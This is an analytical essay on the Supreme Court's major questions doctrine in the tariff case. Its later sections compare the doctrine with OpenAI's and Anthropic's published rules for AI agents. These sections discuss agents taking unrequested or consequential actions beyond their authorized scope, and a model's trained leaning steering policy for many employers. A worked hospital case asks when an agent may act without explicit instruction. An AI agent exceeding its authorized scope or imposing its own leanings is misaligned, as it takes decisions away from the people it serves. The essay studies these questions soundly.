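| Barrett (concurring) | Not cited | Not cited |
| Kagan (concurring in part) | Not cited | Not cited |
| Jackson (concurring in part) | Not cited | Not cited |
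| Thomas (dissenting) | Not cited | An amendment that James Madison proposed in 1787, on what the Constitution allows |
| Kavanaugh (dissenting) | "Vigorous policy debates", which he said judges should not resolve | Restated the rule that failed bills matter, but did not apply it to tariffs |

Gorsuch and Justice Thomas were arguing about which powers Congress may constitutionally delegate. Gorsuch cited the House's rejection of the postal proposal as evidence that early members thought such a power had to stay with Congress. Thomas replied that this was hard to reconcile with the many broad delegations early Congresses enacted.

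Thomas drew a different inference from Madison's amendment, which would have said that Congress could delegate powers that were not legislative or judicial. The Constitutional Convention rejected it after other delegates called it unnecessary, and Thomas concluded that nobody disputed the principle. In this case, the proposal is known to have failed because people thought it would change nothing. A judge who knew only that the Convention had rejected the amendment might easily have concluded that the delegates disagreed with the principle.

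In *West Virginia* (2022), Justice Gorsuch defended the Court against Justice Kagan by saying that failed bills bear only on whether a question is major. In the tariff case, Justice Kavanaugh agreed that the tariffs were major, and then discussed four clues to whether Congress had clearly authorized them. Under the first clue, which concerns new uses of old statutes, he wrote that the Court is more skeptical when Congress has repeatedly declined to authorize the action. Gorsuch said that Kavanaugh had described the clues "largely as I would". He may not have had this detail in mind, but if he accepts it, a failed bill can count against the government both on whether the question is major and on whether Congress clearly authorized the action, and his answer to Kagan no longer works.

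Roberts made better use of *FTC v. Bunte Brothers* (1941) than he had in the power plant case, where he cited it to support his passage on the failed climate bills. This time he cited it only for the point that no earlier President had found a tariff power in the 1977 Act, and all six Justices in the majority joined that passage. Disuse is also imperfect evidence. Kavanaugh objected that the Act is not a "use-it-or-lose-it" power, and that recent Presidents may simply not have faced emergencies in which tariffs would help. But Presidents who imposed tariffs under other laws had an obvious reason to notice if the Act offered an easier way.

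Kavanaugh used political attention as evidence of what the Act means, but in the President's favor. In a prime-time address in 1971, President Nixon announced a 10 percent tariff on almost all imports. His lawyers later defended it under an older statute that also contained the words "regulate" and "importation", and an appeals court agreed with them in 1975. Kavanaugh argued that after such a public episode, anyone paying attention in 1977 would have understood those words to cover tariffs. Roberts replied that a single, expressly limited ruling from a specialized court had not settled their meaning. Whoever is right, this publicity is more relevant than the debates cited in the earlier cases, because it came before Congress passed the Act and could have affected how people read it.

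### The tariff power Trump had asked for

Any Justice looking for a failed proposal could have cited Trump's first-term request for wider tariff powers, which Baum mentions. In his State of the Union address in February 2019, Trump asked Congress to pass the United States Reciprocal Trade Act, which would have let him match another country's higher tariff on the same product. Congress did not pass it.

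By the standards of *West Virginia*, this is strong evidence that the question was major. Trump himself had asked for the power he later claimed, and he claimed more than he had asked for, since he said he could set any rate on any product, whatever tariffs the other country charged. In the tariff case Gorsuch warned again about the temptation to bypass Congress, but neither he nor the other five Justices who ruled against Trump mentioned the request. Thomas did not mention it either. Kavanaugh left it out when he applied his four clues, although it would have counted against the President under the rule he had just restated.

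The opinions do not explain the omission. Roberts may have thought the sums involved were proof enough of the question's importance. He can hardly have been trying to win over Kagan's group, because they did not join the part of his opinion where the request would have belonged.

Leaving the request out was right in any case. The 2019 bill would have created a standing power that did not depend on an emergency, so a member of Congress could have opposed it while believing that the 1977 Act already allowed tariffs in an emergency. The bill's failure is also no evidence of what Congress meant in 1977. But the same reasons supported leaving the climate bills out of the power plant opinion, and Roberts and Gorsuch have not said what distinguishes the two cases.

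### Did the Justices vote by party?

The table shows how each Justice voted on the tariffs and in the five earlier cases from 2021–23. Jackson joined the Court in time for only the last of those five, on student debt.

| Justice | Party of appointing president | Votes against Democratic policies, 2021–23 | Vote on Trump's tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts | Republican | 4 of 5 | Against |
| Thomas | Republican | 5 of 5 | For |
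| Alito | Republican | 5 of 5 | For |
| Gorsuch | Republican | 5 of 5 | Against |
| Kavanaugh | Republican | 4 of 5 | For |
| Barrett | Republican | 5 of 5 | Against |
| Sotomayor | Democratic | 0 of 5 | Against |
| Kagan | Democratic | 0 of 5 | Against |
| Jackson | Democratic | 0 of 1 | Against |

Three Republican appointees applied the doctrine against a Republican president, Trump, who had appointed two of them. If every Justice had voted along party lines, the tariffs would have survived 6–3. *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, published in Notice & Comment, points out that Gorsuch and Barrett are now the only Justices who have voted against the government in every recent major questions case. These votes are good evidence that the doctrine is more than a device for blocking Democratic policies.

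Gorsuch's vote is the most informative of the three. He thought that tariffs fit the ordinary meaning of "regulate", but he ruled against Trump because the Act did not grant the power clearly. Barrett thought the most natural reading excluded tariffs, so she did not need the doctrine to rule the same way. Levin doubts that the doctrine changed anyone's mind. He finds no sign in Roberts's opinion that Roberts would have decided any point differently without it, and he says that Gorsuch never suggested he would have either. Gorsuch did not say so outright, but his reading of "regulate" suggests that the doctrine affected his vote.

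The other six justices voted along party lines. Some or all of them may have had good legal reasons for doing so, but the votes alone don't show whether they did.

The case is also an imperfect test because free trade was long a Republican cause. A judge with traditional conservative views on economics could have disliked both the vaccine rule and the tariffs. Deacon and Litman argued that a judge's own worldview shapes what looks extraordinary, and a judge can have a conservative worldview without being loyal to Trump.

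The ruling also did little to test Deacon and Litman's narrower claim, that judges notice a controversy more readily when their own party objects. All six Republican appointees had joined the opinion in *West Virginia* that cited a national debate and failed bills, and none of them counted the debate over tariffs against the President. Deacon and Litman would have predicted this. But with trillions of dollars at stake, the Justices did not need evidence of controversy to see that the tariffs were important, and the Court ruled against the tariffs without it.

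### The dissenters' reasons

Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, wrote that he remained a "strong proponent" of the doctrine. He gave two independent reasons why it did not defeat the tariffs.

Kavanaugh's first reason was that Congress had clearly authorized the tariffs. Besides Nixon's tariffs, he relied on a unanimous 1976 decision that upheld President Ford's fees on imported oil. Ford had acted under a provision that let him "adjust the imports" of a product but did not mention tariffs. Kavanaugh added that everyone agreed Trump could use the 1977 Act to block all imports from China, and thought it made little sense that Trump could not charge a $1 tariff on them instead. Roberts answered that Ford's statute referred to duties in nearby text and let the President take whatever action he "deems necessary". He also thought a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises money.

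People who did not support Trump could accept this argument too. Kavanaugh took much of it from Judge Richard Taranto, an Obama appointee, who wrote a dissent for four judges when a federal appeals court ruled against the tariffs. It is still hard to see how the authorization was *clear*, since the Act's words are general and the only precedent for using them to impose tariffs came from Nixon's lawyers, after someone had sued.

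Kavanaugh's second reason was that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Congress often deliberately gives Presidents wide discretion in dealing with other countries, he argued, so courts have no reason to presume that it kept the large decisions for itself. Roberts replied that the President depended entirely on what Congress had granted, because the government had conceded that he has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime.

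Gorsuch would relax the doctrine only where the President has independent constitutional authority, such as over the military. Gorsuch asked how Kavanaugh's exception fits with the cases on power plants and vaccines, given that climate change and the pandemic were global problems. Kavanaugh could fairly answer that the statutes in those cases regulated American power plants and workplaces, while the 1977 Act is about foreign property.

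One way to judge whether the dissenters' reasons are sincere is to check whether they held them before those reasons helped Trump. Thomas did at least in part, since he suggested in a 2015 case, two years before Trump first took office, that the usual limits on delegation do not apply to foreign trade. But that view concerns what Congress may delegate, and Gorsuch pointed out that it does not show what Congress did delegate in this Act. Gorsuch added that Thomas had applied the major questions doctrine to student debt, which Congress could presumably also delegate entirely under Thomas's theory.

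Thomas and Alito are open to a further charge of inconsistency. Kavanaugh argued that the Court should treat the tariffs as it had treated President Biden's vaccine rule for health workers, which it upheld under general language about health and safety. Kavanaugh had voted to uphold that rule, but Thomas and Alito, who joined his opinion, had voted against it. Judges may accept a precedent they opposed, but neither explained the change.

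A better test would be a case in which a Democratic president used a foreign affairs statute for something Republicans disliked. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, discusses one candidate, the Biden administration's limits on exports of advanced computer chips to China. He thinks the limits on civilian technology could be vulnerable under Gorsuch's approach, because the President has no power of his own to stop a private company from selling its products abroad. Kavanaugh's exception would presumably protect them. Another possible test came up at oral argument, where the government acknowledged that its reading would let a future President put tariffs on gasoline-powered cars to fight climate change. If the three dissenters upheld that tariff too, the charge of partisanship against them would be much weaker.

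### Gorsuch on his colleagues' consistency

Gorsuch wrote 46 pages, many of them about whether his colleagues were being consistent. He began with Kagan's group, asking why they now read broad words narrowly. In their earlier dissents, they had stressed that the statutes were broad and that some were written for emergencies. The 1977 Act is also broad and meant for emergencies. It gives power to the President personally, and it lets him do things more drastic than impose a tariff, such as block imports altogether.

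Gorsuch thought Kagan and the justices who joined her had used the major questions doctrine without admitting it. Kagan had noted that the claimed tariff power was unparalleled, that no President had claimed it before, and that Congress does not usually delegate in this way. Gorsuch replied that courts consider these same factors under the doctrine.

Kagan answered in a footnote that, given how much Gorsuch seemed to want converts, she "almost" regretted telling him that she was not one. She said she had used the same method in every case, and that it will favor the executive only sometimes because Congress writes different kinds of delegation. Levin agrees with her and calls the criticism odd, since judges regularly read one broad statute more generously than another.

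Kagan is right that a consistent method can produce different results, and the tariff and student debt statutes do differ. Congress had set limits elsewhere in the law on when a President may impose tariffs and on when the government may cancel a student loan. The student aid statute expressly let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" such limits in an emergency, but the 1977 Act contains no similar permission to set aside the limits in other tariff laws. Gorsuch does not address this difference, though his comparison still shows how much depends on a judge's sense of what Congress would normally do. Kagan relies on that sense too, and party could influence it as easily as it could influence a judgment about what is major.

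Gorsuch complained that the dissenters accepted the right test but applied it too leniently to the President. He accused Kavanaugh of "a little grade inflation" on the four clues and thought only the one about expertise favored Trump.

### Is significance enough?

Max Sarinsky, a lawyer who had filed a brief in the case with colleagues, analyzed the Justices' votes in Notice & Comment a week after the ruling. He concluded that most Justices require more than a policy's significance to trigger the doctrine. The power must also be "unheralded", meaning the executive has not claimed it before, and it must transform the role Congress gave the official. On this view, an expensive, hotly debated rule would not be major if the agency had long made rules of the same kind.

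Sarinsky counts a majority against applying the doctrine on the basis of significance alone. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett found all three features in the tariff case, and Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson seem to think that the doctrine should rarely or never apply. That makes six votes, or five without Gorsuch, who in 2022 had treated great political significance as a sufficient trigger.

The count is a reasonable prediction, but the Court has not adopted it as a rule. Roberts showed that the tariffs had all three features without saying that a policy must have all of them. Kagan's group rejects the doctrine and did not endorse any test for when to apply it. Still, Roberts concluded that Trump needed clear authorization because of the "breadth, history, and constitutional context" of the power he claimed. It would be strange to leave significance off that list if it were enough by itself.

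Kavanaugh takes the other view. He described major economic and political significance as the usual trigger, and considered whether the power was new only when he asked if Congress had clearly authorized it. Counting Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch's 2022 position, there are four potential votes for treating significance as sufficient, one short of a majority. Lower courts have also been divided. Sarinsky reports that some applied the doctrine because of significance alone, at times citing Gorsuch's suggestion that billions of dollars in private costs would be enough. Sarinsky notes that $2 billion is a modest sum in an economy of more than $30 trillion.

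If Sarinsky is right, controversy matters much less in deciding whether a question is major. It can help show that a policy is politically significant, but opponents could not make a familiar kind of rule major just by protesting it. A new hard-hat standard from OSHA, for example, would not raise a major question even if it drew protests nationwide.

Controversy could still decide a case in which an agency does something new and far-reaching at little economic cost. Ashcroft's rule against prescribing lethal drugs in Oregon is an example. It directly affected only a few dozen patients a year, and its significance was mostly moral and political. A court that wants proof that such a rule is significant has little to cite except the public debate.

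## What AI developers' rules say about contested politics and unrequested actions

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a company's payment system. When a user gives it a goal, it has to work out which steps the goal authorizes, a little like a government agency interpreting a broad statute.

Two leading developers publish the rules they want their models to follow. Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. OpenAI has a longer document, the Model Spec, which it has revised several times, most recently on October 29, 2026. Both companies give guidance on politically contested subjects and on acting without being told to.

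### What a model should say about politics

Under the October 27, 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a model should by default present moral and political questions without taking a side. If a user asks "Should euthanasia be legal?", which is close to the question behind the Oregon case, the model should describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives. If a user asks whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, it should explain the arguments on both sides.

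OpenAI also warns against false neutrality. A model should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. If someone asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, it should say yes rather than call this a complex question with many perspectives. The model therefore has to decide whether a question is really contested before answering it. OpenAI teaches this mostly through examples, along with a brief statement that balance is unnecessary where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view.

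Under a similar default in Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral words, and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. The constitution comes closer to defining a contested question, describing it as one on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people won't like it.

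Under this definition, a heated argument does not make a question contested. During the pandemic, Americans argued about whether vaccination made infection more likely and about whether large employers should require vaccination. Only the second argument depended on values, but a court counting protests and speeches would have found plenty of controversy about both.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec tells models never to avoid a topic "solely because it is sensitive or controversial", on the theory that refusing to discuss a polarizing issue favors the status quo. A user who asks for a one-sided essay should generally get one. A developer building on the model can also change the default, for example by instructing it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action.

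A stricter political rule forbids a model from producing content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. The model may write a candidate's speech addressed to everyone, but not a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. No user or developer can switch this rule off, even with a clear instruction. OpenAI's separate usage policies forbid customers from using its models for political campaigning or lobbying.

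### What a model may do without being told

The 2025 Spec already contains something like a requirement of clear authorization. OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority, which determines who can override it and how:

- **Root:** nobody can override these rules in a conversation, including OpenAI itself.
- **System:** only OpenAI can change them.
- **Developer and user:** developers can override both kinds, and users can override the user-level ones, but only explicitly.
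- **Guideline:** context is enough. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing.

OpenAI's user-level rules differ from its guidelines much as major questions differ from ordinary ones. A sensible inference about what the user wants can override a guideline, just as an ordinary statute can support an agency's action by implication, but only an explicit instruction from someone with authority can override a user-level rule. However, OpenAI sorts the rules in advance, whereas a court decides that a question is major after the agency has acted.

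OpenAI's rules also say that a model should consider the purpose behind an instruction when interpreting it, but should never pursue broad goals in ways that the instructions do not directly state or logically require. For example, if a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest how to approach the colleague but must not message the colleague on its own.

The company applies the same limit to its own broadest goal, benefiting humanity. A model may use that goal to interpret the Spec, but should never take actions aimed directly at benefiting humanity "unless explicitly instructed to do so". A model that undertook a large political project because of that goal alone would therefore break the rules, even if its reasoning was good. Justice Gorsuch wanted similar protection against officials who find a large power in a phrase like "safe and healthful working conditions".

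For longer tasks, the user and the model should agree on a "scope of autonomy" that covers which smaller goals the model may pursue, how much time, money and access it may use, and when it must stop for approval. The model must stay within that scope even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. Some activities are off limits unless an instruction explicitly authorizes them. OpenAI's examples are hacking, deception, acquiring resources, creating further agents and self-modification.

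Within the scope, a model should keep side effects small and prefer steps that are easy to reverse. These examples from the 2025 Spec show what OpenAI thinks is worth a question:

| What the user asks for | What the model should do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a memory leak, with automatic code changes switched on | Make the fix without asking | The product's settings already define the scope |
| Book a business trip to London | List the planned bookings and a $4,000 limit, then wait for approval | It will spend money and has had to guess some preferences |
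| Unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails | Offer to show the list first, and archive the emails instead of deleting them | Mistakes would be hard to undo |
| Follow the security instructions on a company web page | Ask about the steps that would weaken security | Someone may have tampered with the page |
| Analyze customer feedback with an outside service and post a summary on a public blog | Propose removing personal details and showing the user a draft | Private information could leak |

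In the email example, the user has expressly asked for the deletion. Under the major questions doctrine, clear authorization from Congress would settle the question. OpenAI wants a model to check anyway, because asking takes little effort and a deleted message may be gone for good.

OpenAI warns against asking too many questions, because users who have to confirm every trivial step may get into the habit of approving everything. In *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, it says agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

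Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should hold what it does on its own initiative to a higher standard than what someone has asked it to do. The constitution gives the example of a financial adviser, who is more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments unprompted than for doing so on the client's instructions.

Claude should stay within what its principals have authorized and avoid high-stakes actions they have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. The best time to pause for confirmation is usually just before a destructive step. But waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to ask while it keeps working, or make its choices reversible.

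The "would prohibit if asked" test resembles Justice Barrett's babysitter example. Both depend on a guess about what the principal would say, and neither requires the principal to have foreseen the action. But Claude's test applies to high-stakes actions and depends on whether the principal would likely object, while Barrett looks for signs of permission.

### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI has since reorganized the Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. "Human agency" here means people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

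The company's reason for the change suggests somewhat more room for judgment. OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human values so that they can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", and that they should remain faithful to human intent and oversight. An agent with a broad instruction is in such a situation, and these two requirements can conflict.

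In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts and reports that OpenAI moved its rule on side effects from the root level to the user level. Users and developers can now override the rule, but only explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change but notes that Claude Opus, when consulted, answered that it made no practical difference because users could already do much the same thing.

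If anything, the rule's demotion to the user level makes it more like a requirement of clear authorization. A root rule applies whatever the user says, so the user's permission makes no difference. At the user level, the rule protects users who have said nothing about side effects, but it stops applying once they expressly accept them.

Under the new version, models should also check when a person might not endorse a request on reflection. In OpenAI's example, a model can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email, but must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". An agent therefore can't justify an unrequested action by saying that the user would eventually have agreed to it. Mowshowitz adds that models may not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step or taking it indirectly.

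Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the considerations conflict. The angry email is arguably one of them, since almost everyone agrees that it is worth a second look. That example is less useful to an agent whose user wants to endorse a ballot measure in the company's name, because the user may be calm and half of the customers may be pleased.

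### Whether controversy requires an explicit instruction

None of the rules described so far makes political controversy alone a reason for an agent to wait for an explicit instruction. OpenAI's 2025 rules on political subjects cover what a model says or writes. Its rules on scope and side effects depend on cost, reversibility, privacy, security and doubt about what the user wants. Anthropic's guidance on even-handedness concerns how Claude talks about contested questions. Anthropic's higher standard for uninstructed behavior applies to both harmless and divisive subjects.

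Anthropic's closest guidance is a passage on pluralism. Where feasible, Claude should act in ways that people with very different outlooks could reasonably accept, and should take seriously those who would object. An agent following this guidance would have some reason to hesitate before a divisive action. But it would still have to weigh the objections even if the user had explicitly told it to act, whereas under a clear authorization rule that instruction would settle the matter.

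The October 2026 Spec adds a default on following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America. An agent could plausibly read this default as a reason to keep an employer out of politics. But Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one, both philosophically and in practice, which is some reason to expect that it still separates political speech from unrequested action.

Existing rules can still cover many contested actions indirectly. The 2025 Spec tells models to assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being". This works well for choosing a hotel, since most people would rather stay near their meetings, but on a question that splits the country 55 to 45, a model that assumes the majority's view will be wrong about nearly half of its users. The Spec also tells agents to be cautious when the user's "goals or values are unclear", which is usually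 the case on a divisive question.

In that situation, controversy matters because it makes the user's wishes hard to guess, whereas the Supreme Court treated it as a sign that a question was important. When an agent knows its user well, a question can be controversial without the user's wishes being unclear. Suppose a campaign group that has opposed a pipeline for ten years tells its agent to publicize its position. The pipeline may be as controversial as ever, but the agent has little doubt about what the group wants. Under OpenAI's rules, the agent might still ask about the cost or the audience, but the national controversy would give it no further reason to ask.

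The rules also limit whose disagreement can count as an instruction. In the 2025 Spec, web pages and other tool outputs have no authority unless someone higher in the chain of command has granted it. If an agent reads a newspaper column demanding that companies like its employer stay out of a dispute, it may treat the column as information about how people would react, but not as an order. Similarly, an agent could use the newspaper article and the Speaker's remark that Chief Justice Roberts cited in the student debt case only to learn that a dispute exists.

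Whether developers should add a rule about contested actions is a separate question from whether they have one.

### Tests of political even-handedness

The usual way to measure political bias in a model is to compare its answers. In November 2025, Anthropic published an automated test that uses pairs of prompts requesting the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an essay supporting one party's health policy and an essay supporting the other's. The test covers hundreds of political stances. A grading model checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused.

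By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more even-handed than OpenAI's GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 4, and about as even-handed as xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies have all since released newer models. Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models as the grader, which is a reason for caution. But Anthropic also published the test so that others could run it, and two competitors did about as well as Claude.

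The prompts are already about political disputes and the model only has to treat the two sides alike, so a good score does not show that it can tell which questions are contested. A model that gave balanced answers to everything, including settled questions, could easily score well. To measure whether a model can tell the difference, a test would have to mix contested questions with settled ones that sound political, and mark the model down for confusing the two.

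An agent's task is harder because nobody tells it that the subject is political. Suppose a user tells an agent to renew last year's event sponsorships, and one of the events has since become the center of a fight over transgender athletes. The instruction doesn't mention politics, so the agent will miss the problem unless it looks up the event and connects what it finds to the payment. A model that can write fairly about transgender athletes could still send the money without considering the controversy.

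Balance is also less useful when a model acts than when it answers questions. A model asked about a contested policy can give both sides, but an agent deciding whether to renew a sponsorship must either pay or not pay, and either choice may look partisan to someone. The closest equivalent to a balanced answer is to ask the user what to do, and a test of essays does not measure whether the agent asks.

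### Tests of whether models follow the rules

OpenAI has a broader set of tests for how well its models comply with the Model Spec. OpenAI reported these overall rates:

| Model | Compliance with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, generally do better than the faster "Instant" models from the same period. The models have improved substantially since GPT-4o, though GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking.

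These figures combine every kind of behavior in the Spec, including personality and tone, so they are very weak evidence of whether an agent asks before a consequential step. If 5 percent of the test cases checked for asking first, a model could fail all of them and still score 95 percent.

Researchers could test whether agents respond to controversy by giving them pairs of tasks, only one of which touches a political dispute. The two tasks would match in the breadth of their instructions, the money involved, the publicity and the difficulty of undoing a mistake. If an agent stopped to ask in 60 percent of the contested tasks and 20 percent of the others, the dispute would be affecting its behavior. If it asked in 60 percent of both, it would be reacting to something else, such as the money.

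Without that matching, the result would be hard to interpret. Contested actions are often public and hard to undo, so an agent following only the rules on side effects would ask about many of them anyway.

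## Should an AI agent wait for explicit instruction before a contested action? A worked case

A specific case makes it easier to judge whether developers should add a rule about contested actions. The case below is invented, including all its figures.

A hospital group has 6,000 employees and a board of ten directors. The board has put an AI agent in charge of staff policy with one instruction: "Keep absences low and stay within the law." The agent can rewrite the staff handbook, change rosters and order supplies. The group already requires staff to be vaccinated against measles. Last year the agent added a whooping cough vaccine requirement on its own, and the board did not object. Staff who decline a required vaccine must wear a mask around patients.

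The agent is considering adding the flu vaccine, which it expects to cut winter absences by a tenth. The law allows this. At first, nobody inside or outside the hospitals is arguing about vaccination.

### What a broad instruction permits

The board never mentioned flu, so the agent has no express authority to require the vaccine, but it may have implied authority. The usual American test is section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which Justice Barrett drew on in her babysitter opinion. That section lets an agent do what the principal's words designate or imply, and anything "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them.

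Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), an online law textbook, illustrates the test. An agent hired to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline at the principal's expense, and one hired to buy first-edition gaming books may sign the purchase contract. But if the bookseller bullied the principal at school and slips in a clause that sends any claim about the bullying to private arbitration, the agent has no authority to accept it. No reasonable person would take an instruction to buy books as permission to give up a trial over an unrelated claim.

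The flu requirement looks more like the gasoline example. It serves the stated goal, belongs to staff policy, and follows a step the board accepted last year. In this version, the agent may go ahead.

Courts developed these rules for people, and software differs from people in important ways. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) compare implied authority with what computer scientists call value alignment, since both have to work even though nobody can list every limit in advance. But they point out that a human agent who spends $150 on an errand with a $100 limit may owe the principal $50, while software faces no such penalty. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) recommend treating agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, rather than applying it to AI directly. On that approach, section 2.02 is still a good description of how the board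 would want the hospital's agent to behave, though it doesn't settle who pays when the agent goes wrong.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose flu vaccination becomes a national controversy. Several states have banned requirements like this one, though not the state where these hospitals are, and people are protesting outside hospitals elsewhere. The agent learns only a little from this about what the ten directors want. Some may have strong views, and others who favor vaccination may not want the hospitals in the news. The agent should therefore be less confident that the board would approve than it was when flu seemed no different from whooping cough.

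Suppose again that there is no national controversy, but that the board voted down the same requirement last year, seven to three. Under section 2.02, if the agent knows what the principal meant by its words, that meaning prevails over what a reasonable person would understand by them. If the board gave its instruction after the vote, it probably did not intend a general phrase to authorize what it had just rejected. If the instruction came first, the vote looks like a correction to it. In both cases, the agent should not go ahead on its own.

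A vote like this is far better evidence than the failed bills in the Supreme Court's cases. The directors who voted are the people who gave the instruction, or at least sit on the same board, and they can narrow the agent's authority by a simple vote, without the agreement of a second chamber or a president. Their reasons still matter, because they may have objected to the price of the vaccine, which has since halved, or thought staff policy was the agent's job and needed no vote. The agent can read the minutes and, if they don't explain the vote, ask the directors.

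The case is different if a director proposed the requirement but the meeting ran late and the board never discussed it. Like a bill that dies in committee, the proposal is poor evidence of what most directors think, but it does show that one director considered vaccination a matter for the board. A court has to decide its case on whatever evidence it has, so it may be tempted to treat such a bill as an answer. The agent can ask instead, so it only needs enough doubt to justify a question, and one director's view is probably enough.

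The controversy might also begin a month after the board gives its instruction. That would trouble a textualist judge reading a statute, but agency law takes later events into account. Under section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), authority ends once the agent should conclude that "the principal no longer would assent". The size of the controversy matters only as evidence of how the board would react.

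Later events can also change what an instruction requires. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent sent to buy groceries, including eggs, just after an outbreak of bird flu. Ordinarily the agent should get the best price, but now it has to weigh a very high price against coming home without a staple food. Similarly, if 300 nurses say they will resign over the flu requirement, the requirement may no longer keep absences low. The agent would have to take that into account even if the board did not care about the politics of vaccines.

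In the last variation, patients' families and a doctors' union are demanding the requirement while a nurses' group opposes it, so doing nothing is now contested too. If controversy prevents the agent from changing the policy without explicit instruction, it should also prevent the agent from keeping the policy. The agent must do one or the other, so it needs a default until the board answers.

Keeping the existing policy is usually sensible, because the board can still adopt the requirement later. But waiting is not neutral, because a later requirement can't prevent flu cases that have already occurred. The agent could reduce this harm by offering free vaccination at work and telling the board when a requirement would come too late to help.

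### The argument for waiting

The case for a rule that an agent must wait for explicit instruction goes roughly like this:

1. An agent may do only what its principal has authorized.
2. A broad instruction does not authorize a decision that the principal would want to make itself.
3. Principals want to make contested decisions themselves.
4. Whether to require vaccination is contested.
5. So the agent must wait for an explicit instruction before requiring it.

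The first premise is ordinary agency law, and section 8.09 of the *Restatement* states it as a duty. The second is plausible because implied authority depends on what the agent can reasonably infer about the principal's wishes.

The third premise resembles the Oregon case's implicit claim that Congress keeps contested questions for itself, and it has some of the same problems. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that instructions can be ambiguous on purpose. A principal may think the agent's training will make it better able to decide when the question arises, or that nobody could list every contingency beforehand. A board may also like having an agent to blame. Still, the premise is more plausible for a hospital board than for Congress, because ten directors can settle a question in an afternoon and so have less reason to delegate it.

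If the board does want someone to blame, there is still an argument for making the board decide, because staff who lose pay or a job under a policy should be able to identify a person who chose it. But this argument rests on what the hospital owes its staff, not on what the board wants, and it applies equally to a harsh policy that has caused no public dispute.

The fourth premise raises the question of who contests vaccination. A vaccine requirement fits the definition of a contested issue in Anthropic's constitution, because people with different values disagree about it. But uninformed anger also matters when predicting the board's reaction, because directors may worry about it. A model might also miss a bitter dispute in one hospital that newspapers never reported, or wrongly assume that a national dispute extends to hospitals where everyone is content.

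The argument therefore equivocates on "contested". The third premise is plausible if the word means that the directors themselves would consider the matter open and sensitive, but the agent's evidence for the fourth premise will usually show only that strangers are arguing about it. For the argument to work, the agent needs some reason to think that the strangers' dispute matters to its board.

Even if all four premises are true, the agent need not wait for a separate instruction for each requirement. The board could tell it in advance that it may set vaccine requirements, including ones that people object to. The American Law Institute has a comparable rule for conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. The principal may consent to a specified type of transaction that could be expected in the ordinary course, if the agent has disclosed the material facts. The hospital's agent should likewise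 mention the protests when it asks for standing permission.

A better argument for a special rule about controversy does not depend on the third premise. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent told to buy a phonograph for under $500. It chooses the more expensive of two identical ones because the seller has promised to help end animal cruelty and the agent's training favors that cause. A model could have a similar leaning about vaccine requirements. If it managed staff policy for a thousand employers, all of them might adopt one side's policy without anyone having chosen it, whereas a thousand human managers would not all lean the same way.

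Requiring the model to ask first would return those decisions to a thousand different people. This would not remove the leaning entirely, since the model would still write the question and choose which facts to include.

### Getting an answer from the principal

A person can often answer an AI agent's question in minutes, which Congress cannot do for the EPA. A board may meet only once a month, but it can name someone, such as the medical director, to answer between meetings. Section 8.09 requires agents to follow lawful instructions from people the principal has designated.

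A needless request for permission therefore does much less harm than a needless demand that Congress pass a law. It still does some harm, and Kolt warns that requests for clarification can undermine the value of delegating.

Asking first is also better than apologizing afterward, because the hospital may not be able to undo what its agent has done. If the agent orders 6,000 doses without authority, the supplier may still be able to hold the hospital to the contract under the doctrine of apparent authority. The doctrine protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of something the principal said or did, that an agent has the principal's permission.

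The comparison with Congress becomes closer when the board cannot agree. Suppose the agent asks and the directors split five to five. There is no majority either to require vaccination or to forbid the agent to require it, much as Justice Breyer found no majority in Congress for or against FDA jurisdiction over tobacco. But a deadlock in Congress leaves the old statute in force, along with whatever power it granted. Under section 2.01 of the *Restatement*, an agent has actual authority only if it reasonably believes that the principal wishes it to act, and an agent could not reasonably believe that of an evenly split board.

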